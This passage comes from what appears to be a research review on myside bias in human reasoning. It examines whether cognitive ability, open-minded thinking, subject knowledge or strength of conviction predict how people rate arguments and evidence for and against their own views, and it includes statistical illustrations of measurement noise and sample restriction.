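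As with the two raters compared earlier, the more sensitive participant is less likely to prefer a weak argument for their own side over a strong one for the other side.

Researchers who describe the Argument Evaluation Test don't always distinguish the weight people give to an argument's quality from the weight they give to their own opinion. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, write that the test can be thought of as a direct measure of the absence of myside bias. But the score stands for the ability to rate quality independently of opinion, and someone can score high and still add as many points as anyone else to arguments they agree with. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman gave the test to 50 Finnish volunteers along with a long questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). People did better on the test if they were less dogmatic and more willing to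 change their minds in the face of facts. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on tolerance of other people and not judging them by their opinions, had no relation to test performance. The sample was small, and few of the correlations were statistically significant.

### Actively open-minded thinking

The 13-item AOT questionnaire that Stanovich and Toplak recommend has an estimated reliability of .84, where 1 would mean no random error. It uses "opinion" instead of "belief" because religious people may take "belief" to mean their faith and then look less open-minded than they are. Stanovich's group used earlier, longer versions in the studies described below.

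AOT scores predict other kinds of reasoning well. Stanovich, West and Toplak's battery of 20 tests of rational thinking covers such things as probability, overconfidence and the evaluation of evidence. Scores on a 30-item version of the questionnaire correlated with all 20 tests, and predicted performance on 17 of them even after controlling for cognitive ability. People with higher AOT scores also tend to be less superstitious, with correlations between −.38 and −.59 in several of the group's later samples.

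Myside bias is the exception. In the study of 112 undergraduates, its size did not correlate with AOT, dogmatism or need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). Stanovich and Toplak also describe the links as negligible in the 2007 experiments on smoking and drinking and in the paragraph-grading experiments. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman note, however, that people with higher AOT scores offered more evidence for their views in the 2005 study of people's theories about social problems. This resembles Perkins's finding on intelligence, since people can produce more evidence for a view without weighing it fairly.

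Reviewers disagree about what two of these studies found. In 2007, Robyn Macpherson and Stanovich had participants write arguments and evaluate experiments, and measured their AOT and need for cognition. Stanovich and Toplak say that none of the four resulting correlations was significant. However, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, cite the study as evidence that people with a high need for cognition were more biased when evaluating an experiment. They also cite the paragraph-grading experiments as showing that people high in need for cognition or in some aspects of AOT were the least biased, whereas Stanovich and Toplak see almost no relation. A very small correlation could fit both descriptions of the paragraph-grading results. With 1,200 participants, a correlation of .06 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 0.5% of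 the variation.

Other researchers have found more support for the idea that open-minded people are less biased. Marin and her colleagues mention a 2005 study by Klaczynski and Lavallee of reasoning about participants' own occupations, and a more recent one by Caddick and Feist about climate change. In both, people who scored high on need for cognition or on aspects of AOT were less influenced by their existing views. Overall, dispositions may reduce bias, but any benefit seems to depend on the topic and on which disposition the researchers measure.

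### Open-minded partisans and climate change

Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin compared the opinions of American liberals and conservatives on climate change. Liberals and conservatives with high scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were further apart than those with low scores. If open-mindedness led people to discount their political loyalties, the high scorers should have been closer together.

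Kahan and Corbin measured opinions, not ratings of arguments, so their finding does not show that open-minded partisans judge evidence less fairly. Two people can weigh arguments fairly and still move further apart in their opinions if they encounter different arguments. Someone who likes to look for information may also know more about what their own side thinks, and so hold a position closer to it.

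Neil Stenhouse and his colleagues then looked for the same pattern, but in their data the gap between liberals and conservatives on climate change did not depend significantly on AOT in either direction. In a later study, they had participants rate the strength of arguments and found no sign that AOT scores were related to myside bias in the ratings. Stanovich and Toplak regard this result as an exact parallel to their own. The later study is one of the better pieces of evidence that AOT questionnaires do not identify people who rate arguments fairly, because it used ratings and the two groups work independently.

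Both research groups also found that AOT correlates with political ideology or party at about .20 to .30, with conservatives scoring lower. If the questionnaire measured resistance to myside bias, conservatives should show more of the bias than liberals, but they do not.

### True or false headlines

Recent studies have used larger sets of traits. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave participants 15 measures, including the five main personality traits, self-esteem, narcissism, intellectual humility, belief in conspiracies, AOT and a set of trick puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In the first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans judged whether each of 80 headlines was true or false. Half of the headlines were true. Half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. In the second study, 222 people with favourable or unfavourable attitudes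 to COVID-19 vaccines judged 80 statements about the vaccines. Neither study asked participants to rate arguments.

The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, as Wolfe and Kurby did with arguments. They calculated how well each person told true statements from false ones, and measured myside bias as how much more readily the person accepted statements that suited their views. A person with average scores in the first study would accept about 48 per cent of headlines that suited their party and about 25 per cent of those that did not.

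Here are the correlations for the two measures that bear most closely on ability and open-mindedness:

| | Telling true from false: politics | Telling true from false: vaccines | Myside bias: politics | Myside bias: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick puzzles (cognitive reflection) | .30 | .32 | .11 | −.12 |
| AOT | .28 | .37 | .13 | −.12 |

People who did well on the puzzles or scored high on AOT were clearly better at telling true statements from false ones. By the conversion given earlier, about 60 in every 100 people in the upper half on either measure were also in the upper half on this skill. The correlations with myside bias were weak and changed direction between the studies. In the first study, the correlation for AOT was positive, which would mean that open-minded people were slightly more biased, but it shrank to .05 when the researchers took party into account.

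None of the other 13 measures had a reliable link with myside bias either, though the researchers had originally expected ten of the 15 to have one. The best candidate was the need to belong. People who scored higher on it were slightly less biased in both studies (−.13 and −.16), but this link was no longer significant once Hubeny and colleagues controlled for party or for attitude to vaccines.

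These samples are too small to rule out a weak relationship. With 222 people in the vaccine study, a correlation of −.12 is compatible with true values from about −.25 to just above zero. Averaging the vaccine and political studies gives a correlation of about .01 for the puzzles and .02 for AOT, although the vaccine study alone might suggest that reflective people are somewhat less biased. Another limit is that Hubeny and colleagues tested judgments of fact. People may apply other standards to arguments about what is right, where there is no true or false answer to recall.

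### Spotting bad arguments

Marin and colleagues used argument ratings, and their results are the strongest recent evidence that some kinds of thinking skill reduce the bias. They recruited 1,325 Finns, most of them well educated, and asked their views on legalising cannabis, legalising euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. Participants then rated 50 fallacious arguments, ten on each topic and half of them on each side, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). One was that the world should not use more nuclear power because it is unnatural to split atomic nuclei by force. Participants also rated 20 strong arguments, included as filler. They were asked to be as objective as they could and to consider only how well each argument was justified.

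Participants rated fallacies that supported their own side 2.63 on average and those that opposed it 1.98. Their attitudes explained about 21 per cent of the variation in ratings of a given set of fallacies, and their thinking styles and scientific reasoning explained about 7 per cent more.

The researchers combined four measures into a score they call cognitive sophistication: AOT, the trick puzzles, a test of scientific reasoning, and low reliance on intuition. People with higher scores gave lower ratings to the fallacies, especially those on their own side. The average correlation between score and rating was −.39 for friendly fallacies and −.11 for opposing ones, so more sophisticated people had a smaller gap between their ratings of the two.

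The individual measures behave differently, which matters for the null results on AOT. From the regression weights and the spread of the ratings, one can work out roughly how many points a rating changes when a person is one standard deviation higher on a measure and the same on the others:

| Measure | Friendly fallacies | Opposing fallacies | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
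| Scientific reasoning | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Trick puzzles | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Need for cognition | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Reliance on intuition | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.06 |

People with high AOT scores were stricter about bad arguments on both sides to nearly the same degree. The myside score subtracts one side's ratings from the other's, so the extra strictness mostly cancels out. A person one standard deviation above the average on AOT would have a gap between the two sides' ratings only about 4 or 5 per cent smaller than average. Marin and colleagues use this cancellation to explain why earlier researchers found no relationship between AOT and myside bias. It also illustrates how a disposition can improve a person's judgment of arguments without making it more impartial.

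Scientific reasoning and the puzzles had larger effects on the gap, around 17 and 14 per cent, mainly because people who did well on them were better at rejecting fallacies on their own side. The study did not test cognitive ability directly, but both measures overlap with it, so the result seems to challenge the finding that ability and bias are unrelated.

But the rating scale could produce part of the pattern. Fallacious arguments for the opposing side already had an average rating of 1.98 on a scale that starts at 1, and Marin and colleagues accept that this left skilled reasoners little room to rate them lower. Because the study analysed only bad arguments, being better at spotting fallacies automatically reduces the measured bias. A person who gave every fallacy a 1 would show no gap, however biased they were about better arguments. If the researchers had also compared ratings of the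 strong arguments, they could have seen whether sophisticated people were more generous to good arguments for the other side.

The participants' attitudes may also have affected the result, since more sophisticated participants tended to be more favourable to the positions in the study. The topics were less tied to party loyalty than, for example, gun control in the United States. The instruction to be objective may have helped the people most able to follow it, a possibility that applies to cognitive ability in particular.

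### Does skill with numbers make partisans more biased?

Kahan and his colleagues have argued that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their politics, so the gap between partisans widens as numeracy rises. Later studies have had mixed results. Marin and colleagues list several in which more sophisticated people interpreted information about gun control, climate change or COVID-19 with more bias, and others, including one by Michael Stagnaro and colleagues, that did not find this. They add that nearly all of the evidence for the effect comes from the United States. Numeracy may widen the gap on some divisive American issues, but the evidence does not support a general rule.

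### Knowledge of the subject

A small study from China suggests that knowledge of an issue may matter more than general ability. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026) first asked 57 college students which side they agreed with on the safety of genetically modified food. Wearing eye-tracking glasses, the students then read two passages of similar length side by side, one arguing that the food is safe and the other that it is not. After a short distraction task, they wrote down as many arguments as they could for each side.

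Students spent about 36 per cent of their viewing time on the passage that matched their opinion and 29 per cent on the other. They then wrote 189 arguments for their own side and 128 for the opposite side, and no student wrote more for the opposite side than for their own. Students who spent relatively more time on their own side's passage tended to write more lopsided lists of arguments.

Students who scored higher on a test of knowledge about genetically modified food had less lopsided lists, with a correlation of −.72. The correlation was −.59 for a questionnaire about scientific knowledge, on which high scorers tend to think that scientific claims need evidence and can change over time. Students who scored higher on either measure also tended to divide their attention more evenly while reading.

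These correlations are far larger than any in the studies of intelligence, and they are probably too large. The knowledge test had ten questions, but all the students answered three correctly and two others did not help to separate strong students from weak ones, so in effect it had five. Its reliability was about .60, which means that random error would normally limit its correlation with even a perfect measure to about .78 (the square root of .60). A correlation of −.72 would therefore mean that knowledge accounts for nearly all the differences in bias, which is hard to believe. Correlations from 57 people are also imprecise, and a larger study would probably find a weaker one.

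Ban and colleagues did not measure intelligence or ask students to rate arguments. A student who knows more about genetically modified food can think of more arguments against their own view, and so produce a more balanced list without being any fairer. Knowledge less easily explains how students divided their attention between the two passages, though informed students may also find the opposing passage easier to read. Knowledge could also explain why undergraduates' lists in Toplak and Stanovich's study became more balanced with each year at university. Neither result shows that knowledge makes people grade the other side's arguments more evenly.

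## Whether the weak link is a product of measurement

A near-zero correlation between ability and myside bias may mean that ability makes no difference to the bias. Alternatively, researchers may have measured the bias too crudely, in groups of people too similar to one another, to detect the difference ability makes. The second explanation is plausible because most of the studies used students, and some calculated each person's bias from very few ratings.

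Suppose that ability and myside bias correlate at −0.30 in the general population, so that abler people tend to be less biased. That is about as strong as the link between intelligence and the other reasoning tasks that Stanovich and West reviewed. The figures in the next two subsections illustrate how much of this correlation a study could miss, and they don't come from any study.

### Noise in the scores

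The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. The rest comes from chance, such as a misread sentence or a moment of impatience. If a grade for one paragraph has a reliability of 0.7, 30 per cent of the variation in grades is due to chance.

A myside score is usually the difference between two ratings, and a difference is often noisier than the ratings themselves. Part of what the two ratings have in common is how generous the person is as a grader. Subtracting one rating from the other removes that common part, but it doesn't remove the random errors, which add up. When the two ratings vary equally, the reliability of the difference is

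(r_xx + r_yy − 2r_xy) / (2 − 2r_xy)

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two ratings and r_xy is the correlation between them. If both reliabilities are 0.7 and the ratings correlate at 0.5, the result is (1.4 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.4. The reasoning behind the formula is simple. If each rating has a variance of 1, then 0.3 of it is error, so the difference contains 0.6 of error. The total variance of the difference is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which leaves 0.4 for real differences in bias.

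The result depends heavily on the correlation between the two ratings. If they were uncorrelated, the difference would be as reliable as the ratings, at 0.7. If they correlated at 0.6, its reliability would fall to 0.25. On a heated issue, people who rate their own side's paragraph highly may rate the other side's especially low, which would make the myside score more reliable than in this example.

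Noise in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the reliabilities of an ability test and a myside score are 0.9 and 0.4, the square root of their product is 0.6, so measurement error would shrink a true correlation of −0.30 to an observed −0.18.

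The paragraph-grading task is especially open to this objection because, as *Myside bias* describes the scoring, a person's bias on abortion is one grade minus another. Averaging several such differences would reduce the noise. If one pair of paragraphs gives a score with reliability R, the average over k similar pairs has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), so six pairs would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.8.

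### Samples of people with similar ability

The narrower range of ability among students also weakens correlations. In the extreme case, if every participant had the same ability, ability couldn't predict anything. If the spread of ability among students is u times the spread in the population, and the true relation follows a straight line, the correlation among students is

u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

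where r is the correlation in the population. With u = 0.6 and r = −0.30, this gives −0.19. Noise then reduces it to −0.11. In practice the result would be slightly weaker still, because a test that is reliable in the whole population is less reliable among people who are all fairly good at it.

Detecting a weak correlation takes a large sample. A study has 80 per cent power if it would find a statistically significant result 80 times out of 100 when the link is real. For a correlation of size r, that takes about 3 + (2.80 / artanh r)² participants, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. When r is small, artanh r is close to r, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of participants needed.

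| Illustration, starting from a true correlation of −0.30 | Correlation a study would find | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| General population, perfect measures | −0.30 | 85 |
| General population, noisy measures | −0.18 | 240 |
| Students, perfect measures | −0.19 | 225 |
| Students, noisy measures | −0.11 | 630 |

Toplak and Stanovich tested 112 undergraduates. Under the conditions in the last row, a study of that size would detect the link only about one time in five, so their null result doesn't rule out a link. With 1,484 people, a correlation of −0.11 would be significant 99 times out of 100.

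However, Stanovich and West's study of 1,484 students compared groups such as smokers and non-smokers and did not give each student an individual bias score. Suppose the gap between two groups is half a standard deviation and shrinks by 0.15 for each standard deviation of ability in the general population. Among students, with the narrower spread of ability assumed above, the gap would shrink by only 0.09 for each standard deviation of ability within the student group. One comparison with 740 students would detect this about a quarter of the time, so eight such comparisons would produce about two clear results on average. Finding very little evidence in eight comparisons therefore counts only modestly against a link of this size.

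### How well the objection holds up

The paragraph-grading experiments are a better test, because each of their more than 1,200 participants had an individual score. If the correlation with ability across all of them were exactly zero, the margin of error would be about 0.06 in either direction. Correcting for the noise and the narrow range of ability, on the same pessimistic assumptions as before, would widen that margin to about 0.16. Ability could still be reducing the bias slightly, but a true correlation of −0.30 would be very unlikely. Even if the reliability of the scores were only 0.25, the lower limit would be about −0.20.

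Stanovich and his colleagues answer the objection about students by pointing to correlations of exactly zero. This is a weak reply for any one small study, because if the correlation among students were really −0.11, a study of 112 people would still find a zero or positive correlation about 12 per cent of the time. The reply is stronger when many studies find the same thing. Noise shrinks a correlation without changing its direction, so if ability did reduce the bias, most studies would find slightly less bias among higher-ability participants. But in the comparison of 15 political positions, the bias was never smaller in the higher-ability group.

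Researchers measured many other biases in the same kind of sample, and Stanovich and Toplak report that almost every cognitive bias in their early studies correlated with intelligence. A narrow range of ability among the students would have weakened those correlations too, yet they remained visible, so it is hard to attribute the weak link for myside bias to that range alone. This comparison doesn't rule out the other half of the objection, because the myside scores may have been less reliable than the scores for the other biases.

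Hubeny and colleagues published the reliabilities needed to check whether measurement explains the weak link. Their myside scores, based on 80 judgments per person, had a reliability of .75 for political headlines and .70 for statements about vaccines. The score for telling true headlines from false ones was slightly less reliable in the political study, at .68, yet only that score clearly correlated with performance on the trick puzzles. The same people solved the same puzzles and judged the same headlines, so neither noise nor a narrow range of ability explains the difference.

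Given the measures' reliabilities (about .77 for the puzzles), a true correlation of −.30 between puzzle scores and myside bias would have appeared as about −.23 in the political study and −.22 in the vaccine study. The observed correlations average about .01, with a margin of error from −.08 to .10 if the true correlation is the same for both topics.

Hubeny and colleagues recruited adults online. Their samples, with average ages of 40 and 45 and education ranging from no high school diploma to a doctorate, were broader than a group of undergraduates but not representative of the population. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, recruited a more representative sample of 1,359 German adults, chosen to match the population on education, voting, age and gender. Participants judged 20 factual statements as true or false, half about climate and energy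 and half about migration and security. The correct answer suited the political left for ten statements and the right for the other ten. One statement in the second group was that an electric vehicle takes more energy to produce than one with a combustion engine, which is true.

The bias score is the difference between a person's accuracy on the two kinds of statement, with the same conversion Z as in d′:

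b′ = Z(accuracy where the right answer suits the right) − Z(accuracy where it suits the left)

A positive score means a lean to the right and a negative score a lean to the left. In an earlier sample of 446 people, the score had a reliability of .65. Stolp and colleagues also measured the size of the score regardless of direction, which is closer to what this report calls myside bias. This size correlated at .01 with education and at .15 with political knowledge, so people who knew more about politics leaned slightly further to one side or the other.

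Education is an imperfect stand-in for ability, and Stolp and colleagues warn that noise in their measures probably weakened the correlations. To estimate how much, suppose education correlates at 0.5 with ability, ability correlates at −0.30 with the size of the bias, and education is related to the bias only through ability. Education would then correlate at −0.15 with the bias, or −0.09 if the size score had a reliability of 0.4. With 1,359 people, the margin of error around the observed correlation of 0.01 runs from about −0.04 to 0.06, which excludes −0.09. However, the size score is itself flawed, because random mistakes give even an unbiased person a score above zero, and a left-wing person whose judgments happen to favor the right also counts as biased.

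Some evidence favours the sceptics. Marin and colleagues found a smaller bias among people who were good at scientific reasoning and the trick puzzles. Each person rated 50 arguments, which should produce a less noisy score than a difference between two grades. We would expect this result if noisy measurement had been hiding a link, although the lower limit of the rating scale could also explain it.

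Together, these results make a correlation as strong as −0.30 unlikely, at least for the kinds of ability that puzzles and schooling reflect. They are compatible with a weak one, perhaps around −0.10, which would help little in predicting any one person's bias.

### Whether a person is biased across issues

Researchers have mostly tried to predict myside bias as though it were a stable trait. If it is, someone who strongly favours their own side on abortion should tend to do the same on gun control. Psychologists call this consistency domain generality.

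There seem to be few stable differences between people in how prone they are to myside bias. According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who show a lot of it in one domain do not tend to show a lot in another, but some beliefs reliably provoke more bias than others. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), a chapter in a book on the science of belief, likewise describes the bias as very dependent on content in most circumstances. Everyone could still be biased, since Toplak and Stanovich's undergraduates favoured their own side on average on every issue, but the same students were not necessarily the most biased each time.

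Stolp and colleagues measured each person's bias on two issues, climate and migration. The direction of the bias correlated at .35 between the issues, which they take as evidence that the bias is not purely issue-specific. The direction is fairly consistent because people who are left-wing about the climate tend to be left-wing about migration as well. The size of the bias, which is what matters for whether some people are more biased than others, correlated at only .10.

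Even the .10 correlation between the sizes of the leans may not reflect a general tendency to be strongly biased. If the lean on each issue followed a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of .35 between the leans would by itself produce a correlation of about .11 between their sizes. In the data, the average lean was slightly to the left on climate and more clearly to the right on migration, so the expected figure would be closer to zero. But each issue had only ten statements, so noise must have weakened the correlation. If the size scores for each issue had a reliability of 0.4, the observed .10 would correspond to a true correlation of .25, which is still low.

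Low consistency across issues limits how well any test of a personal trait can predict bias. Suppose bias on any two issues correlates at .10 because each person has a general tendency toward bias that affects every issue equally. Even a perfect measure of that tendency would then correlate with bias on a single issue at only √.10, or about .32. If ability correlated at −.30 with the tendency, it would correlate with bias on one issue at about −.09. If there were no general tendency, ability could still affect bias on particular issues, for example because able people happen to know more about them, but it couldn't predict bias consistently from one issue to the next.

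A researcher could measure someone's bias about abortion perfectly, with dozens of paragraphs, and still learn little about their bias on immigration. More ratings on the same issue reduce noise in the scores, but only more issues can show whether people have a general tendency toward myside bias. The formula for adding pairs of paragraphs also works for adding issues. If bias scores on different issues correlate at .10, an average over three issues has a reliability of only .25 as a measure of the general tendency, and reaching .80 would take 36 issues.

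People's standards for good thinking are more consistent. In *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, Baron and Streicher (2021) asked adults in four studies (108 to 166 participants each) how much people should look for drawbacks in the option they favour and consider alternatives. Each study covered 20 or 32 situations, ranging from a scientist about to publish the cause of a disease to someone buying a birthday present. Participants thought looking for drawbacks mattered more in some situations than in others, but those who valued it more than most people did so across all of them.

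Baron and Streicher measured what people approve of, not how they treat arguments they dislike, so the consistent standards they found can exist alongside a bias that varies from issue to issue. Those standards were also only partly predictable. A general questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted answers better for some situations than for others, and this pattern almost reversed from one study to the next.

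### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would ask a broad sample of the general population to rate arguments on many issues. The issues should not all divide people along the same political lines, or researchers could mistake a consistent political outlook for a consistent bias. On each issue, participants would rate several pairs of arguments, with one argument for each side and both of similar strength. Some pairs would be strong and others weak, so that researchers could separate the bias from sensitivity to argument quality. Participants would also take several different tests of cognitive ability.

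The researchers would then fit a latent-variable model, which treats each score as an imperfect sign of something that cannot be observed directly. For person i, issue j and pair of arguments m, the difference between the two ratings would be

D_ijm = μ_j + G_i + S_ij + e_ijm

Here μ_j is the average bias on the issue, G_i is the person's general tendency toward bias, S_ij is whatever is particular to that person on that issue, and e_ijm is noise. Several pairs per issue allow the model to separate S from e, and many issues allow it to separate G from S. The model likewise treats ability as what the different tests have in common, and estimates its correlation with G after removing the noise from both. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) applied a latent-variable approach to the broader question of whether rationality and intelligence are distinct in *Understanding the relationship between rationality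 and intelligence*.

If G hardly varied between people, there would be no general bias for cognitive ability to reduce, and researchers would have to study the link between ability and bias one issue at a time. If G did vary but had no correlation with ability, the original finding would stand, without the usual doubts about noise and student samples. A clear negative correlation would mean that the earlier studies had missed a real effect.

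If the bias were measured with a reliability of .80 and ability with .90, such a study would need about 120 people to detect a true correlation of −0.30 and about 1,100 to detect one of −0.10. Measuring the bias that reliably might take dozens of issues. A latent-variable model can work with fewer issues because it estimates the measurement noise and corrects for it, but the estimated correlation is then less precise, so the study needs more people.

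## What does predict the bias: the instructions and the strength of the conviction

Stanovich and his colleagues have offered two explanations of why intelligent people favour their own side as much as everyone else does. The first is that most of the tasks never tell participants to set their opinions aside, so the more intelligent ones don't use their greater ability to do so. The second is that people may hold some opinions so strongly that neither intelligence nor an instruction is enough to keep those opinions out of their judgments.

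### Setting beliefs aside on request

Decoupling means setting aside what one believes while judging whether reasons support a conclusion. Stanovich and Toplak say this requires holding back the first answer that comes to mind, then reasoning about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real world. How well someone can keep this up is part of their cognitive ability, but the tendency to start without a prompt is a thinking disposition.

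Syllogisms, which consist of two premises and a conclusion, test the capacity to reason independently of prior beliefs. In one example, the premises are that everything that is smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked. Participants decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, although the conclusion is false. The instructions tell participants that it is very important to suppose the premises are true, even if they seem false. People with higher cognitive ability show less belief bias on such problems.

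The instructions for grading arguments in the abortion task don't mention the participants' own opinions. In their writing task, Toplak and Stanovich asked students for arguments on both sides, which drew out some opposing ones, but didn't warn them that a lopsided list would count as biased.

An example with invented figures shows why this could matter. Suppose that 90 per cent of more able people can keep their opinion out of a judgment when they try, compared with 50 per cent of less able people. If only 20 per cent of each group think of trying, 18 per cent of the more able group and 10 per cent of the less able group will succeed, and researchers could easily miss the difference. If an instruction makes everyone try, 90 per cent and 50 per cent will succeed.

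Everyday life mostly resembles the task without the instruction, since people reading a newspaper, unlike jurors, aren't told to disregard what they already think.

But people sometimes decouple without being instructed to. In one problem, participants read that Linda cares about social justice and has taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The instructions don't tell participants to ignore the description, yet people who score higher on ability tests and on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) tend to do better on problems of this kind. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the problem itself signals the need to decouple, since most people notice at some level that the description and the logic lead to different answers. Someone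 grading an argument they agree with may notice no such conflict.

### Instructions on heated topics

Comparing syllogisms about cigarettes with paragraphs about abortion doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, because the topics also differ, and few people care whether an absurd premise about smoking leads to an absurd conclusion. A better test is to keep a heated topic like abortion and add the instruction.

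Vladimíra Čavojová and her colleagues tested 387 participants in Slovakia and Poland, mostly university students, whose views on abortion they had already measured. According to The Psychologist, participants judged whether the conclusions of 36 syllogisms followed from their premises, always assuming the premises were true. Their attitudes to abortion still distorted their reasoning.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found much the same with ordinary arguments. Fifty-four students rated arguments for and against seven positions, including abolishing the death penalty and requiring parental consent for abortion. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion. The instructions defined strength as the extent to which the conclusion follows from the premise, and reminded students that this was different from agreeing with it. Even so, on five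 of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated the argument against their view about half as strong as the one for it. The researchers had measured these opinions four to six weeks earlier, so students weren't just trying to be consistent with an answer they had recently given.

Edwards and Smith explain the bias by what people do after reading an argument. Some relevant beliefs come to mind automatically. If the argument conflicts with them, readers search their memory for ways to undermine it, and what they find lowers their rating. They don't do this search when they agree with the argument. Consistent with this, students spent longer reading opposing arguments on the same five issues. When they later listed their thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with, most were objections. On this explanation, students can sincerely follow the instruction and still be biased, because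 they have found more flaws in the arguments they dislike.

Two more findings suggest that formal logic and everyday argument make different demands. Massolo and Traversi (2024), in *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation*, tested 138 people on both. Motivation mattered more than logical ability in both tasks, but myside bias was significantly larger in the informal one. Wolfe and Kurby also cite a 2012 study by Valerie Thompson and Jonathan Evans, in which the size of people's belief bias in formal reasoning did not predict the size of their bias in informal reasoning. How well someone sets facts aside in a logic problem may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will treat an argument about abortion.

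### Beliefs and convictions

In the 2008 paragraph-grading experiments, the strength and content of participants' prior opinions predicted how much they favoured their own side, while cognitive ability did not. Stanovich and Toplak explain this using the psychologist Robert Abelson's idea of a conviction, a belief that someone is emotionally committed to and that matters to their sense of who they are. People have usually also thought more about their convictions than about their other beliefs.

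They illustrate the difference with an imaginary planet called Zircan, which is just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor who heard this would accept it without wanting to argue. A visitor who heard that people on Zircan consider left-handers morally inferior would probably reject that view and argue against it.

Abelson also distinguished testable beliefs from distal ones. A person can check a testable belief by looking, asking an expert or consulting research. Facts can make a distal belief more or less attractive, but they can't settle it. Stanovich and Toplak's example of a testable belief is that health care is the second largest item in the US federal budget. The belief that Americans spend too much on health care is distal, because it depends on what else they could do with the money and how much they value it. Distal beliefs often come from a person's general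 outlook or ideology, and those that express values are the most likely to become convictions.

Stanovich and Toplak argue that belief bias concerns testable beliefs and myside bias concerns distal ones. Education and intelligence would then reduce belief bias because they help people separate what they know from what logically follows, whereas a conviction is much harder to put aside. The division isn't entirely clean. The harm done by second-hand smoke is testable, yet smokers and non-smokers disagreed about it in Stanovich and West's own study, so people can evidently be attached to a factual claim when they have a stake in the answer.

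Some convictions are protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who believes a forest must never be cut down may refuse to say how much money would justify cutting it. People regard these values as moral obligations and often get angry at the thought of violating them. Stanovich and Toplak add that the closer a belief is to a conviction, the more people overestimate how well they can argue for it.

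In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge describe how people sometimes want to reach an accurate conclusion and sometimes want to defend one they already hold. On a political subject, a like or dislike may come to mind automatically, before any facts do, and determine the direction and strength of the bias. An instruction to be fair might fail because readers have already reacted to the argument by the time they try to follow it.

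### Does conviction add anything to having a firm opinion?

Stronger opinions go with more bias partly because of how bias is measured. Suppose opinions run from −3 (firmly against) to 3 (firmly in favour), and everyone rates an argument 0.2 points higher for each point of agreement with its conclusion and 0.2 lower for each point of disagreement. Someone at 3 will rate a supporting argument 0.6 higher than a neutral person would and an opposing one 0.6 lower, which gives a myside score of 1.2. Someone at 1 will have a score of 0.4. The person with the firmer opinion looks three times as biased, although each point of agreement or disagreement changes both people's ratings by the same amount.

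To show that emotional commitment matters separately, researchers have to compare people whose opinions are equally extreme but who differ in how strongly they feel about them. Edwards and Smith did this in their second experiment, with 85 students who were clearly for or against the death penalty and knew about equally much about it. The students rated one argument, that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be executed. Those who disagreed with its conclusion rated it much lower than those who agreed, and those who disagreed and had strong feelings rated it lowest.

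The statistical support for this is thin. The test of whether strong feelings widened the gap between the two sides gave a p-value of .07, narrowly missing the usual threshold of .05, and the students judged only one argument. Wolfe and Kurby's evidence is mixed. In their first experiment, students who considered spanking more important were more inclined to reject arguments against their view of it (a correlation of .33), but there was no reliable link for television violence, or for either topic in the second experiment. Their students rated the importance of both topics at around 4 on a nine-point scale, so many may not have had convictions about either.

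Edwards and Smith found no bias on two issues, the death sentence for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. They suggest that these issues were less familiar and that students knew less and felt less strongly about them. But average strength of feeling alone can't explain the difference. Students felt no more strongly about abolishing the death penalty than about alcohol checks, yet their opinions on the death penalty had a large effect on their ratings. Familiarity may matter because a person who has heard an issue debated has objections ready.

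Because a person's myside bias varies so much from issue to issue, Stanovich and Toplak propose that it may be a characteristic of beliefs more than of people. They recommend studying what makes a belief resist contrary evidence.

This is a useful correction to the search for biased personalities, but it leaves out how strongly each person holds the belief. Some people have deep convictions about abortion, while others have only mild preferences. The best predictor may therefore be the strength of a person's commitment on a given issue, which is neither a general trait of the person nor a fixed property of the topic.

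### Open-mindedness with exceptions

Baron reaches a similar conclusion about people who endorse the standards of good thinking in AOT questionnaires. They probably follow those standards most of the time but "may have gaps when they are strongly committed to a particular view" (quoted in Stanovich and Toplak).

People can sincerely value contrary evidence, score high on the questionnaires and still mark down arguments against their convictions, if the items make them think of opinions they could easily change. One item states that people should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information. Somebody who agrees may be thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke. Stanovich and Toplak doubt that the same person would agree so readily if the item asked about their vote for or against Donald Trump. Replacing "belief" with "opinion" made religious respondents less likely to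 think of their faith, and reduced one version's correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20.

### Attempts to reduce the bias

If people only need a reminder, giving them one should reduce the bias, and it should help people with higher cognitive ability most. If conviction is the main obstacle, reminders should have little effect on issues people care about.

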